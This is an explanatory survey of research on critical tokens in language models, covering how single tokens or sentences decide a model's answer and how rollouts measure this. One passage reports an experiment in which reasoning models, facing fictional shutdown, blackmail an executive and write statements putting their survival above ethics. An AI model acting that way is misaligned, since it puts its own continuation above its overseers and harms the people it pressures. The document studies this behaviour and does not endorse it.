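# Critical tokens in language models: how a few tokens change what a model does, and how to find them

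## Tokens, next-token choice and the meanings of "critical token"

Large language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, one after another. In research on these models, a critical token is one whose choice or presence changes a model's later behaviour far more than most tokens do. An editor could replace most tokens with a near-synonym without consequence, but one word can determine whether a worked solution ends in the right answer, or whether a model complies with a request or refuses it. Most of the research on such tokens dates from 2024 or later. It uses several names for them, with partly overlapping meanings, and one of the names has two meanings.

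### Tokens, types and positions

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. It may be a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a digit. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons why models do not use whole words as their units. First, some writing systems, such as Chinese and Thai, put no spaces between words, and specialists disagree on where a word ends. A Chinese sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words by one standard and five by another. Second, the number of distinct words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length, so any fixed word list will eventually prove incomplete. Units smaller than words avoid both problems because they can be combined to form words that are not on any list.

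Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build the list of pieces, or vocabulary. It starts with single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a collection of documents, turns the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (*Tokenization*, University of Washington lecture slides). Frequent words usually end up as one token and rare words as several.

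The word "token" can mean either an entry in a model's vocabulary (a type) or one occurrence of that entry in a text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the same distinction for words with a sentence about picnickers, which has 16 running words but only 14 distinct ones because "the" occurs three times. Similarly, "wait" is a single vocabulary entry, but a long solution may contain it twenty times, each time at a different position and after different text. One "wait" may open the correction of a faulty sum, while another follows a check that has already succeeded. Each occurrence is critical or harmless in its own position, so lists of "critical words" can mislead. *Imprinting* (2026), which examines how a model's behaviour shifts when it trains on another model's output, therefore gives a rate beside each count, because a word as common as "the" can rank high on such a list although nearly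 all of its occurrences are harmless.

### From a prefix to the next token

The text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the answer already exists, is the prefix. For any prefix the model computes one score per vocabulary entry, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits u into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)), with the sum running over all entries v in the vocabulary.

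Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, give an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The model outputs a probability distribution, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks a token from it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same prefix always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up in about a third of draws. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences because the vocabulary contains a great many odd tokens, which are each very improbable but together come up often enough to affect the text.

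The usual remedy is temperature, a number τ by which the decoding method divides every logit before the softmax. In the toy example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At τ = 10, the four words have probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, which is almost uniform.

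The chosen token then joins the prefix, and the model computes a fresh distribution. After "So long and thanks for all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, where one position earlier it was 0.33. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Hewitt (2025), in *Tokenization*, writes as

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = Π p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

A model that generates from left to right cannot erase a token once it is in the prefix. It can only correct earlier text by writing more, and it has to choose the tokens of that correction from its next-token distributions too.

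### Why one choice can matter

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with the question "Who is the current British head of state?" A model that reasons in writing before it answers may begin with "The current year is" and then has to produce a year. If it writes 2021, the answer that fits is Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, the answer that fits is King Charles. The model may have learned the facts about both monarchs and still give the wrong name, because the year is now part of the prefix and every later token depends on it.

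Suppose the model writes "2021" with probability 0.3 and "2024" with probability 0.7, and that after either year it names the matching monarch 95% of the time. Before the year appears, the chance that the answer will be the Queen is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. One token later, it is 0.95 if the year is "2021" and 0.05 if it is "2024". The outcome distribution, as Bigelow and colleagues call it, is the set of probabilities of the possible final answers given the text so far. In this example, a single token puts 95% of that distribution on one monarch. Greedy decoding would never produce "2021", while sampling would produce it in three answers out of ten.

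The example also shows why the end of an answer can be a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. Once the model has written "The current British head of state is", the name that follows is close to certain, whichever year came before. Bigelow and colleagues criticize methods that estimate a model's confidence from its last few tokens because they miss this uncertainty, which occurred several tokens earlier.

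Bigelow and colleagues consider only alternative tokens that the model is likely to sample. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will differ from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship" or "Billy woke up in a coconut", but they exclude "coconut" because the model is unlikely to choose it. They also allow that a token no reader would suspect could change the outcome. For example, if a model's stories about summer holidays tended to start with "in a" and its science fiction with "in the", the article alone would decide the genre. In their view, that would suggest that the model in effect settles the outcome token by token rather than planning it ahead.

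### Entropy and divergence

Token entropy measures how open the choice at a position is. With p₁, …, p_V for the next-token probabilities over a vocabulary of V entries, it is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. For a position where one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01,

H = −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats,

and for an even choice between two tokens,

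H = −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, use the first of these values as a cut-off and treat any position below it as nearly deterministic. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, point out that entropy is a property of the position. It depends on the whole distribution and not on the token sampled, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another.

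Entropy does not measure how much the choice of token affects the text that follows. If a model is evenly split between "big" and "large", the entropy is 0.693 nats, but the choice has no effect on what follows. In the invented example, the two years have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, which gives a lower entropy of 0.61 nats, yet the choice between them decides the answer. Whether high entropy and large influence tend to coincide in real text has to be tested by measurement.

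Two other quantities each compare a pair of distributions, such as two models' next-token distributions after the same prefix, or the outcome distributions before and after a token.

- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is KL(P‖Q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ). It is zero when the two agree, and it depends on the order: for the two distributions above it is 0.64 nats one way and 1.61 the other.
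- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2.

### Repeated attempts and three kinds of training

Because sampling is random, a model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) spells out,

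pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with p = 0.2 has a pass@10 of about 0.89. In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate n ≥ k attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, this gives a pass@5 of 0.78, against 0.67 from the naive formula. A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the model can solve the problem but often takes a path that fails, and such problems are the natural place to look for a token that decides between the paths.

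Three training methods come up repeatedly in work on critical tokens, and they differ in how they spread the learning signal over a text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. At each position, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the token in the given response. Training lowers the average of these losses, which by default gives every token equal weight, whether it is a comma or the decisive word.

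Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. It raises the probability of the accepted continuation relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The continuations are usually whole responses, but the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, also describes pairs in which each continuation is a single token.

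In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks the final results. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. The model writes a group of answers to the same question and trains on how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Every token in an answer receives the same credit or blame, regardless of what it contributed.

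### Where a critical token can sit

Some critical tokens are in the prompt. A user or developer chose them, not the model, so researchers study them by changing or deleting them and comparing the responses. Others are in the generated text, where the model had alternatives with recorded probabilities, so a researcher can substitute one and let the model continue. In both cases the token acts as part of the prefix. As Jurafsky and Martin note, prompting does not change the model's weights, and such a token stops influencing the output once the text containing it is no longer in the prefix.

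A critical token in the training data acts through the model's weights, so it can change how the trained model responds to prompts unrelated to the text it came from. Researchers can test for this by masking the token from the loss. The token stays in the training text as context for later tokens, but the model is not trained to predict it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a student can pick up a liking for dogs from number sequences written by a "teacher" model that likes dogs. The student trains on the teacher's output, so the same token can be part of what one model generates and then part of what another learns from.

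### Five definitions

The terms for critical tokens in the literature mean different things. Two are defined using success probability, the chance that continuations from a given prefix reach the correct answer.

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forking token (Bigelow and colleagues) | Exchanging the token for a probable alternative markedly changes the outcome distribution | Could the answer have been a different one? |
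| Pivotal token (*Phi-4 Technical Report*) | The token raises or lowers success probability by more than a fixed threshold | Where did the solution gain or lose its chances? |
| Cliff token (Ko and colleagues) | Success probability drops at the token by more than a threshold adjusted for sampling noise | Where did the solution start to fail? |
| High-entropy token (Wang and colleagues) | The token stands at a position of high token entropy | Where was the model unsure what to write next? |
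| Divergence token (Weckbecker and colleagues, following Schrodi and colleagues) | A training token at which teachers with different hidden biases would choose differently | Where does the training text carry a trace of its author's bias? |

Wang and colleagues call their high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", although they identify them without replacing any tokens or checking the outcome. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses "critical token" more narrowly, for the first token in an incorrect solution after which none of the sampled continuations reach the right answer, provided that the success rate also stays below 5% at every later token. In the paper's example, a solution goes wrong at the word "owed", where "paid" would probably have led to the right answer.

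The definitions can classify the same token differently, as the invented numbers for the British head of state show. The right answer is King Charles, and the probability of reaching it is 0.68 before the model writes the year. Writing "2021" lowers it to 0.05, which makes that token forking, pivotal and a cliff. Writing "2024" raises it by 0.27 to 0.95. That makes the token pivotal at the threshold of 0.2 that the *Phi-4 Technical Report* uses as an illustration, but not a cliff, because a cliff must lower the probability. Neither year is critical in Lin and colleagues' sense, since one continuation in twenty still reaches the right answer after "2021". The entropy at this position is 0.61 nats, just below Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 for a high-entropy token.

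## Measuring a token's effect by regenerating the rest of the text

A token's effect appears in the text that follows it, so the direct way to measure it is to keep the text up to that token, have the model finish the answer many times, and count the different outcomes. Each continuation is called a rollout. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and much of the evidence on critical tokens in generated text comes from it. But it takes a lot of compute, and with few rollouts, random variation can make ordinary tokens look critical.

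### Success probability and the outcome distribution

Let V(s) be the success probability of a prefix s. If c of N rollouts from s reach the correct answer, the estimate of V(s) is c/N. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the "potential" of a partial solution and estimates it from 128 rollouts. In reinforcement learning, it is the value of a state. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value equals the success probability because rewards in RLVR are 1 or 0, so the expected reward from a prefix is its probability of success.

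V depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as on the text, so one model may usually finish a half-written solution correctly while another almost never does. V also measures only whether the final answer is right. Bachmann and colleagues examined correct solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They found that in 20% of those written by the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, V stayed near zero until late in the text and then rose sharply. They attribute such late jumps almost entirely to guessing. A step can also be necessary even if V doesn't change. If a model always gets a long multiplication right, V is the same before and after it, but the model may still need to write the multiplication out.

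The outcome distribution gives the probability of each possible answer, instead of grouping answers into right and wrong. V is the probability of the correct answer. The full distribution is useful when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, which leaves V unchanged, and when there is no correct answer, as with the ending of a story.

### The change at a token and the difference between two tokens

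Suppose the model has reached prefix s and samples the token w. We can measure the effect of w as the change in success probability from adding w to the prefix, V(s, w) − V(s), or as the difference in success probability between w and another token w′ at the same position, V(s, w) − V(s, w′). People use "the effect of the token" for both, but the two values can be very different.

In the invented example of the British head of state, writing "2021" changes V by −0.63 and writing "2024" changes it by +0.27, so V differs by 0.90 between the two choices. The changes differ in size because V(s) already reflects what the model is likely to do next, and the model was more likely to write "2024".

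The law of total probability connects these numbers. The model has to write some token next, so the success probability of a prefix is the average over all next tokens, each weighted by its probability:

V(s) = Σ p(w | s) V(s, w).

For the two years, this average is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.68. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) apply the same averaging step to any quantity defined on prefixes and call this step the Bellman operator.

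The average change in V over the tokens a model might sample is therefore zero. V can rise on average only along traces selected for ending well. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among traces with the correct answer, the average V never falls from one token to the next. Individual traces are much less steady. Across six models, only 15% to 45% of the correct AIME 2024 traces counted as monotonic by their measure. The theorem allows this because it is only about averages, although Bachmann and colleagues describe the unsteadiness as going against it.

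Separating w from all the other tokens in the sum gives the exact relation between the two quantities:

V(s, w) − V(s) = (1 − p(w | s)) × (V(s, w) − V_other),

where V_other is the average success probability after the other tokens, again weighted by how likely they are. For "2021" this is 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.95) = −0.63. The factor 1 − p is the important part. If the model was almost certain to write w, then V barely moves when w appears, however disastrous the alternative would have been.

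Reinforcement learning has a name for the change as well. It is the token's advantage, which measures how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues also show that one token updates V in the way that evidence updates a belief under Bayes' rule:

V(s, w) / (1 − V(s, w)) = V(s) / (1 − V(s)) × p(w | s, success) / p(w | s, failure).

The last fraction is how often w comes next in continuations that succeed, divided by how often it comes next in those that fail. In the example, "2024" comes next in 98% of the successful continuations and 11% of the failing ones, so writing it multiplies the odds of success by about nine, from 2.1 to 19. A token that is equally common in both groups does not change V, even if it looks important to a reader.

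### How probable a harmful token can be

The derivation that follows is the author's own and not a published result. Let a token w with probability p lower success probability from a to b. The other tokens can at best lead to the correct answer every time, so V_other is at most 1, and the total-probability identity gives

a ≤ p·b + (1 − p)·1, and therefore p ≤ (1 − a) / (1 − b).

Ko and colleagues report a trace by the model Qwen3-4B on an AIME 2025 problem in which one token lowered the estimated V from 0.69 to 0.34. By the bound, the model's probability of writing that token was at most 0.31 / 0.66, or about 0.47, so it was more likely to write something else. The probability would be 0.47 only if every alternative always led to the right answer. If the alternatives succeeded 80% of the time on average, it would be (0.80 − 0.69) / (0.80 − 0.34), or 0.24. Both values of V are estimates from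 64 rollouts, so these probabilities are approximate.

For a token that raises V from a to b, the same reasoning gives p ≤ a / b. In either direction, the change is at most 1 − p, the probability that the model would have written a different token. For example, a token with probability 0.99 can change V by at most 0.01.

The limit also holds for longer stretches of text. In one solution in *TPPO*, V dropped by an estimated 0.992 between a correct line and the false claim "The only solution is x=0". So before that claim, the model would have solved the problem in more than 99% of its continuations. It failed here because it happened to sample a stretch of text that had a probability below 1%.

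A sampled token can therefore be critical only where the alternatives have a meaningful probability. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to the average, so V after that token can have any value without noticeably changing V(s). A forced substitution, in which a researcher or user inserts a token the model would hardly ever choose, can matter anywhere. If a model copies a plus sign correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, writing the plus has no measurable effect on V, but replacing it with a minus may ruin the solution. Such experiments measure how much the model relies on a token, not where its own sampling decides the answer.

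### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues turned regeneration into a systematic procedure in 2024, under the name Forking Paths Analysis. Data collection has three stages.

1. The model answers a question by greedy decoding. This answer is the base path, and the researchers record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position along it.
2. At each position they consider up to ten of the most probable tokens and keep those with a probability of at least 5%. For every token they keep, they take the base path up to that position, append the token, and sample 30 continuations.
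3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

The answers generated after token w at position t form an outcome distribution, o(t, w). Averaging these distributions over the kept tokens, weighted by token probability, gives the outcome distribution for the position, o(t). This average follows the total-probability identity for every possible answer, except that it leaves out tokens with probability below 5%. The researchers then run two statistical tests. The first tracks o(t) along the base path to detect changes caused by the tokens the model actually wrote. The second compares o(t, w) between tokens at the same position to detect differences that may never appear on the base path.

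The first test is Bayesian change-point detection. At each position, Bigelow and colleagues compute the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between o(t) and the outcome distribution at the start. A statistical model then divides the resulting curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how many breaks there are and where. The researchers accept that a curve has at least one break if the data favour that hypothesis over "no break" by a factor of more than nine. On nearly flat curves, the software at first detected breaks in tiny fluctuations, so they tuned one of its noise settings by hand and added a little random noise to the curves.

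The second test borrows survival analysis from fields such as medicine, where it describes how long patients live. Here the base path "dies" at a position if the model samples a token that leads to a clearly different outcome distribution. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of such tokens at position t, and "clearly different" means a distance above 0.6. The chance of getting through the first t positions without such a token is, in the standard form,

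S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The paper prints one minus the product of the hazards instead, which appears to be a mistake, because that expression would not fall step by step as the paper's survival curves do. Several small hazards can lower survival as much as one large one. In the head-of-state example, "2021" alone gives a hazard of 0.3 at the position of the year. A hazard of 0.05 at each of seven positions lowers survival by about the same amount, since 0.95 to the power of 7 is 0.70, and over 24 positions it lowers survival to 0.29.

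### What the 2024 experiments found

Bigelow and colleagues applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Analyzing one base path required sampling roughly a million tokens.

| Task | Type of question | Traces with at least one change point | Mean survival at the end of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Is the coin still heads up? | 0% | 0.20 |
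| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Mathematics, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Mathematics word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in many subjects, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 questions per task, a share of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The difference between CoinFlip and LastLetter is unlikely to be noise, but the sample is too small to rank the three tasks between 27% and 32%.

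The best-known trace comes from HotpotQA. One step was to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before position 34, the most common answer among the rollouts was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At position 34 the base path continued with "Mia", the first part of the name Mia Sara, and nearly all rollouts from there gave that name, although Mia Sara was born on June 19, 1967. Putting "Robin" at the same position led to completely different outcomes. Greedy decoding had picked the most probable token at every step, but the resulting answer was not the one the model gave most often. Confidence measured at the end of this text would have been close to 100%, while at the first token it was about 40%.

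Other forks occurred at tokens that look trivial. In a word problem about electricity consumption, the likely answer changed depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". In a physics question, the distribution of final answers collapsed when the model wrote the 9 in "9.8". The 9 had a probability of 54% and an 8 had 29%, although the equation just before it came out to 8.9.

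Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks are simply improbable tokens that led the model astray. They found only a very weak, positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. Many of the clearest change points were at tokens the model considered likely. This is compatible with the bound if "likely" means a probability similar to that digit's 54%. Probabilities near 1 would be hard to reconcile with the bound, unless the detection software placed some change points a few tokens away from the real fork.

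The survival figures should be read more cautiously than the change points, because they count dangerous tokens as if the model otherwise followed the base path word for word. In real sampling, the model soon leaves that path through some harmless alternative and may never reach the later dangerous tokens. A survival of 0.20 therefore need not mean that four out of five fresh answers would differ from the base path, and in CoinFlip the outcome distribution hardly moved in most traces. Across all tasks, the number of change points was uncorrelated with the final survival rate, so the change at a token and the difference between tokens are separate quantities in practice as well as by definition.

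### Sampling noise and the true shape of the curves

An estimate of V from N independent rollouts has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/N). For V = 0.5, this is 0.09 with 30 rollouts, 0.06 with 64 and 0.04 with 128. The difference between estimates at two neighbouring positions includes the error from both. With 30 rollouts, the estimates will therefore typically differ by about 0.13 from one token to the next even if the true V stays at 0.5, so a curve may be jagged even if it contains no forks.

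*Forking Fast* (2026) examined how much of the jaggedness is real. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 questions from tinyMMLU, a small subset of MMLU. They resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes much longer reasoning. They drew 200 continuations per alternative token instead of 30, and raised this to 1,000 for two questions. The dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens.

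With that many samples, the outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed abruptly only at a few forks. The researchers split the 1,000 samples into separate subsets and measured how much the estimates from each subset disagreed. If the disagreement is sampling noise, it should shrink with the square root of the sample count, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many rollouts, and much of the token-to-token fluctuation in earlier plots came from sampling rather than from the model.

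The bound explains part of this smoothness. In the traces that Ko and colleagues analysed, between 64% and 78% of tokens, depending on the model, had a probability above 0.99. V can move by no more than 0.01 at those positions, so any larger measured jump must come from noise or the measurement method. Some of their cliff tokens are at these positions. With 64 rollouts and a constant V of 0.5, noise alone would exceed their threshold at about three positions in a thousand, so it could plausibly explain these cases.

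Neighbouring positions mostly share the same outcome distribution, so their samples can be pooled. The smoothing estimator in *Forking Fast* cuts the trace into segments where it finds abrupt changes in this distribution. Within each segment, it averages the answer counts of nearby positions, giving closer positions more weight. Finally, it tunes its settings by checking how well the smoothed curve predicts held-out samples. On Llama, with measurements at every fourth token, smoothing 5 samples per alternative was as accurate overall as using five times as many raw samples. Smoothing 30 samples was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many, and smoothing 100 gave no improvement.

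The estimator helps least where the outcome distribution shifts most, and those positions matter most for finding critical tokens. It still helped near forks with shifts of at least 0.10, but the advantage disappeared for shifts above 0.15 (35 questions). For shifts above 0.20 (21 questions), the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw data. Measuring at fewer positions also increases the error near forks. With 30 samples, the error rose from 0.07 when measuring every fourth token to 0.16 when measuring every sixteenth, at which point the method in effect missed the fork. The error bars are also too narrow. On the development questions, intervals meant to contain the reference value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time.

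The experiments cover multiple-choice questions and two small models, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. According to the paper, Silico, an autonomous research agent built on a language model, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. An independent replication would be valuable because of the narrow scope and the agent's role. The square-root law is the safest finding, since statistical theory predicts it for any independent samples.

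Re and colleagues get more out of the same samples by reusing the next-token probabilities that the model already computes during sampling. Their estimator replaces part of what happened in a sampled text with its average over the possible next tokens. Knowing V for every prefix would remove the noise entirely, but V is the unknown, so the estimator has to use approximations, and the gains depend on the quantity being estimated. For sums over tokens, such as the entropy of a whole text, the method was as good as drawing up to 17 times as many samples. For yes-or-no events, which are more like whether an answer is correct, it reduced the variance by a median of 36% in one application and 12% in another.

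Training a second network to predict V would avoid rollouts, and some reinforcement-learning methods include one, called a critic. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues compared a standard critic with rollout estimates at fixed points along each solution. The critic got the direction of change in V right 50% of the time early in training and 46% at the end, no better than chance. Their own design, which adds up contributions position by position, reached 53% in a controlled comparison, which is reliably better than chance but far too inaccurate to locate individual critical tokens.

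### Resampling whole sentences

The compute needed to measure every token grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions and each position needs a longer continuation. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 traces, or about 2.5 GPU-hours per trace. For long reasoning, several groups therefore measure only at sentence boundaries.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, on ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces, one correct and one incorrect for each problem, averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Regenerating the rest of an average trace 100 times from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens, if the continuations were as long as the text they replaced. Doing so from every token would take nearly 900 million.

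"Thought Anchors" measures a sentence's effect by comparing the answers from rollouts that keep the sentence with the answers from rollouts that start just before it. In the second group, the model often writes much the same sentence again, which hides the effect. The paper therefore keeps only the rollouts in that group whose new sentence differs in meaning, as judged by a numerical measure of similarity. It defines counterfactual importance as the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Because of the filter, this is closer to a comparison between the sentence and a real alternative than to the change in answers when the sentence is added.

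Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about an earlier step scored highest, above those that carry out calculations. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranks calculations highest instead. Bogdan and colleagues object that a calculation may be an inevitable consequence of an earlier plan, and one trace supports them. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, when the correct answer is 19, and its expected accuracy declined from the sixth to the twelfth sentence. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer does not detect this improvement, because after sentence 13 the model has a better plan but has not yet carried it out.

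Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that a model can drop a sentence and then make the same point later. They therefore resample until the content no longer appears in the rest of the trace. The number of attempts this takes is the sentence's resilience, and the resulting change in the outcome is a stricter measure of its importance. They tested four reasoning models on a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant at a company faces shutdown and has compromising emails about the executive responsible. Some traces ended in blackmail. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that formulated a plan had a larger effect. The simpler measure had given all types of sentence roughly equal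 importance.

In the same experiments, the effect of a replacement depended heavily on its source. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero on average, as did sentences copied from other traces. Sentences with the same kind of message that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail altogether. The model often ignored the handwritten and copied sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them. A forced substitution can therefore have an effect at any point in the text, but a weak effect does not prove that the same idea would have little influence if the model expressed it in its own words.

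### What tokens and sentences each leave out

A sentence-level measurement cannot identify the word responsible. A sentence may contain one token that raises V and another that lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out. The filter for meaning is also likely to count two sentences as similar if they differ only in a digit or a parenthesis, so the comparison could miss the forks at "9.8" and at the parenthesis in the GPT-3.5 experiments.

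Measuring one token at a time can miss a decision that the model could word in several ways. A model that doesn't write "Wait" before correcting an error may write "Hmm" or "But" and make the same correction. The success probability then hardly depends on the exact word, so no single token appears important, even though the decision to check was essential. A decision can also be spread over several tokens, each of which changes the success probability too little to distinguish from noise.

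Some influences are spread across a text, so testing one token or one sentence at a time may miss them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also made "Wait" 30% less frequent. A search for critical tokens in these traces could find none above its threshold, even though the whole text had changed the answer.

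## Single tokens at which a correct solution is lost

When a model gets a problem wrong that it was able to solve, its success probability (V) starts higher and falls close to zero by the time it has written the final answer. Three groups have tried to find the token responsible for this fall in mathematical solutions. They all estimate V from rollouts, but they use different criteria. Lin and colleagues look for the token after which no rollouts succeed, the phi-4 team looks for large changes in V in either direction, and Ko and colleagues look for drops in V too large to be sampling noise.

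### The first token after which nothing succeeds

Lin and colleagues took 100 incorrect solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 100 to competition problems from MATH, all written by Llama-3-8B. They drew 64 rollouts after every token and looked for the first token after which none of the 64 rollouts was correct and the success rate stayed below 5% at every later token. They found one in all 100 MATH solutions and in 99 of the GSM8K solutions, and they present this as proof that critical tokens exist.

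The count is weak evidence because nearly every wrong solution must contain such a token. Once the wrong answer is written, V stays close to zero, so there is almost always a first token that meets both conditions. The definition also doesn't require V to drop at that token. Suppose V falls from 0.60 to 0.02 at one token and reaches zero fifty tokens later. With a true success probability of 2%, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 rollouts succeeds, so the token that caused the drop usually won't meet the definition, and a later one will.

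A second experiment is more informative. Lin and colleagues went back to the text just before the critical token, blocked that token, and let the model choose another from its own distribution. About 30% of the continuations then reached the right answer, and for more than 90% of the solutions at least one of 64 did. The score when the model keeps the critical token is zero by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, so only the 30% is a finding. It means that the model often still had a real chance at this point. By the total-probability identity, it also means that V just before the token was at most about 30% on average, so a typical solution was already more likely to fail than to succeed. A 3.5% chance per attempt is enough for a pass@64 of 90%, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

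Lin and colleagues also compared the critical tokens with the tokens that human annotators had marked as the error. The two differed in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Critical token before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| Critical token is the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Critical token after the marked error | 32 | 31 |

A critical token can come after the error because the model may still correct a mistake for a while after making it. It can come before the error if the text already commits the model to a faulty approach that later produces the visible mistake. Lin and colleagues favour this second explanation for MATH, where the critical token came before the error in most mismatches. However, the comparison treats a gap of one token the same as a gap of several sentences, and the first token after which none of the 64 rollouts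 is correct depends partly on chance. Some of the mismatch may therefore just reflect imprecise measurement.

No single type of token dominates. In the GSM8K solutions, 32 of the critical tokens were numbers and 18 were function words such as "the" or "of". In the MATH solutions, 31 were operators such as a plus sign and 23 were function words.

### Pivotal token search

Testing every token takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues generated about 580,000 extra tokens per GSM8K solution and 7.6 million per MATH solution. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes pivotal token search, which takes less computation because it tests long stretches of text first and looks inside a stretch only if V changes across it. The search needs a question, a complete response, a threshold for the change in V, and a way to check answers, such as a known solution or a set of tests for a program.

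1. Take the whole response as the first stretch, and estimate V at its beginning and its end.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than the threshold, or if the stretch is a single token, leave it as it is.
3. Otherwise, cut it in two at the point where the running sum of the tokens' log-probabilities reaches half its total.
4. Apply steps 2 and 3 to the left part, and then to the right part with the left part added to its prefix. Reuse the estimates already made.
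5. When no stretch needs another cut, keep those that consist of a single token across which V changes by at least the threshold. These are the pivotal tokens.

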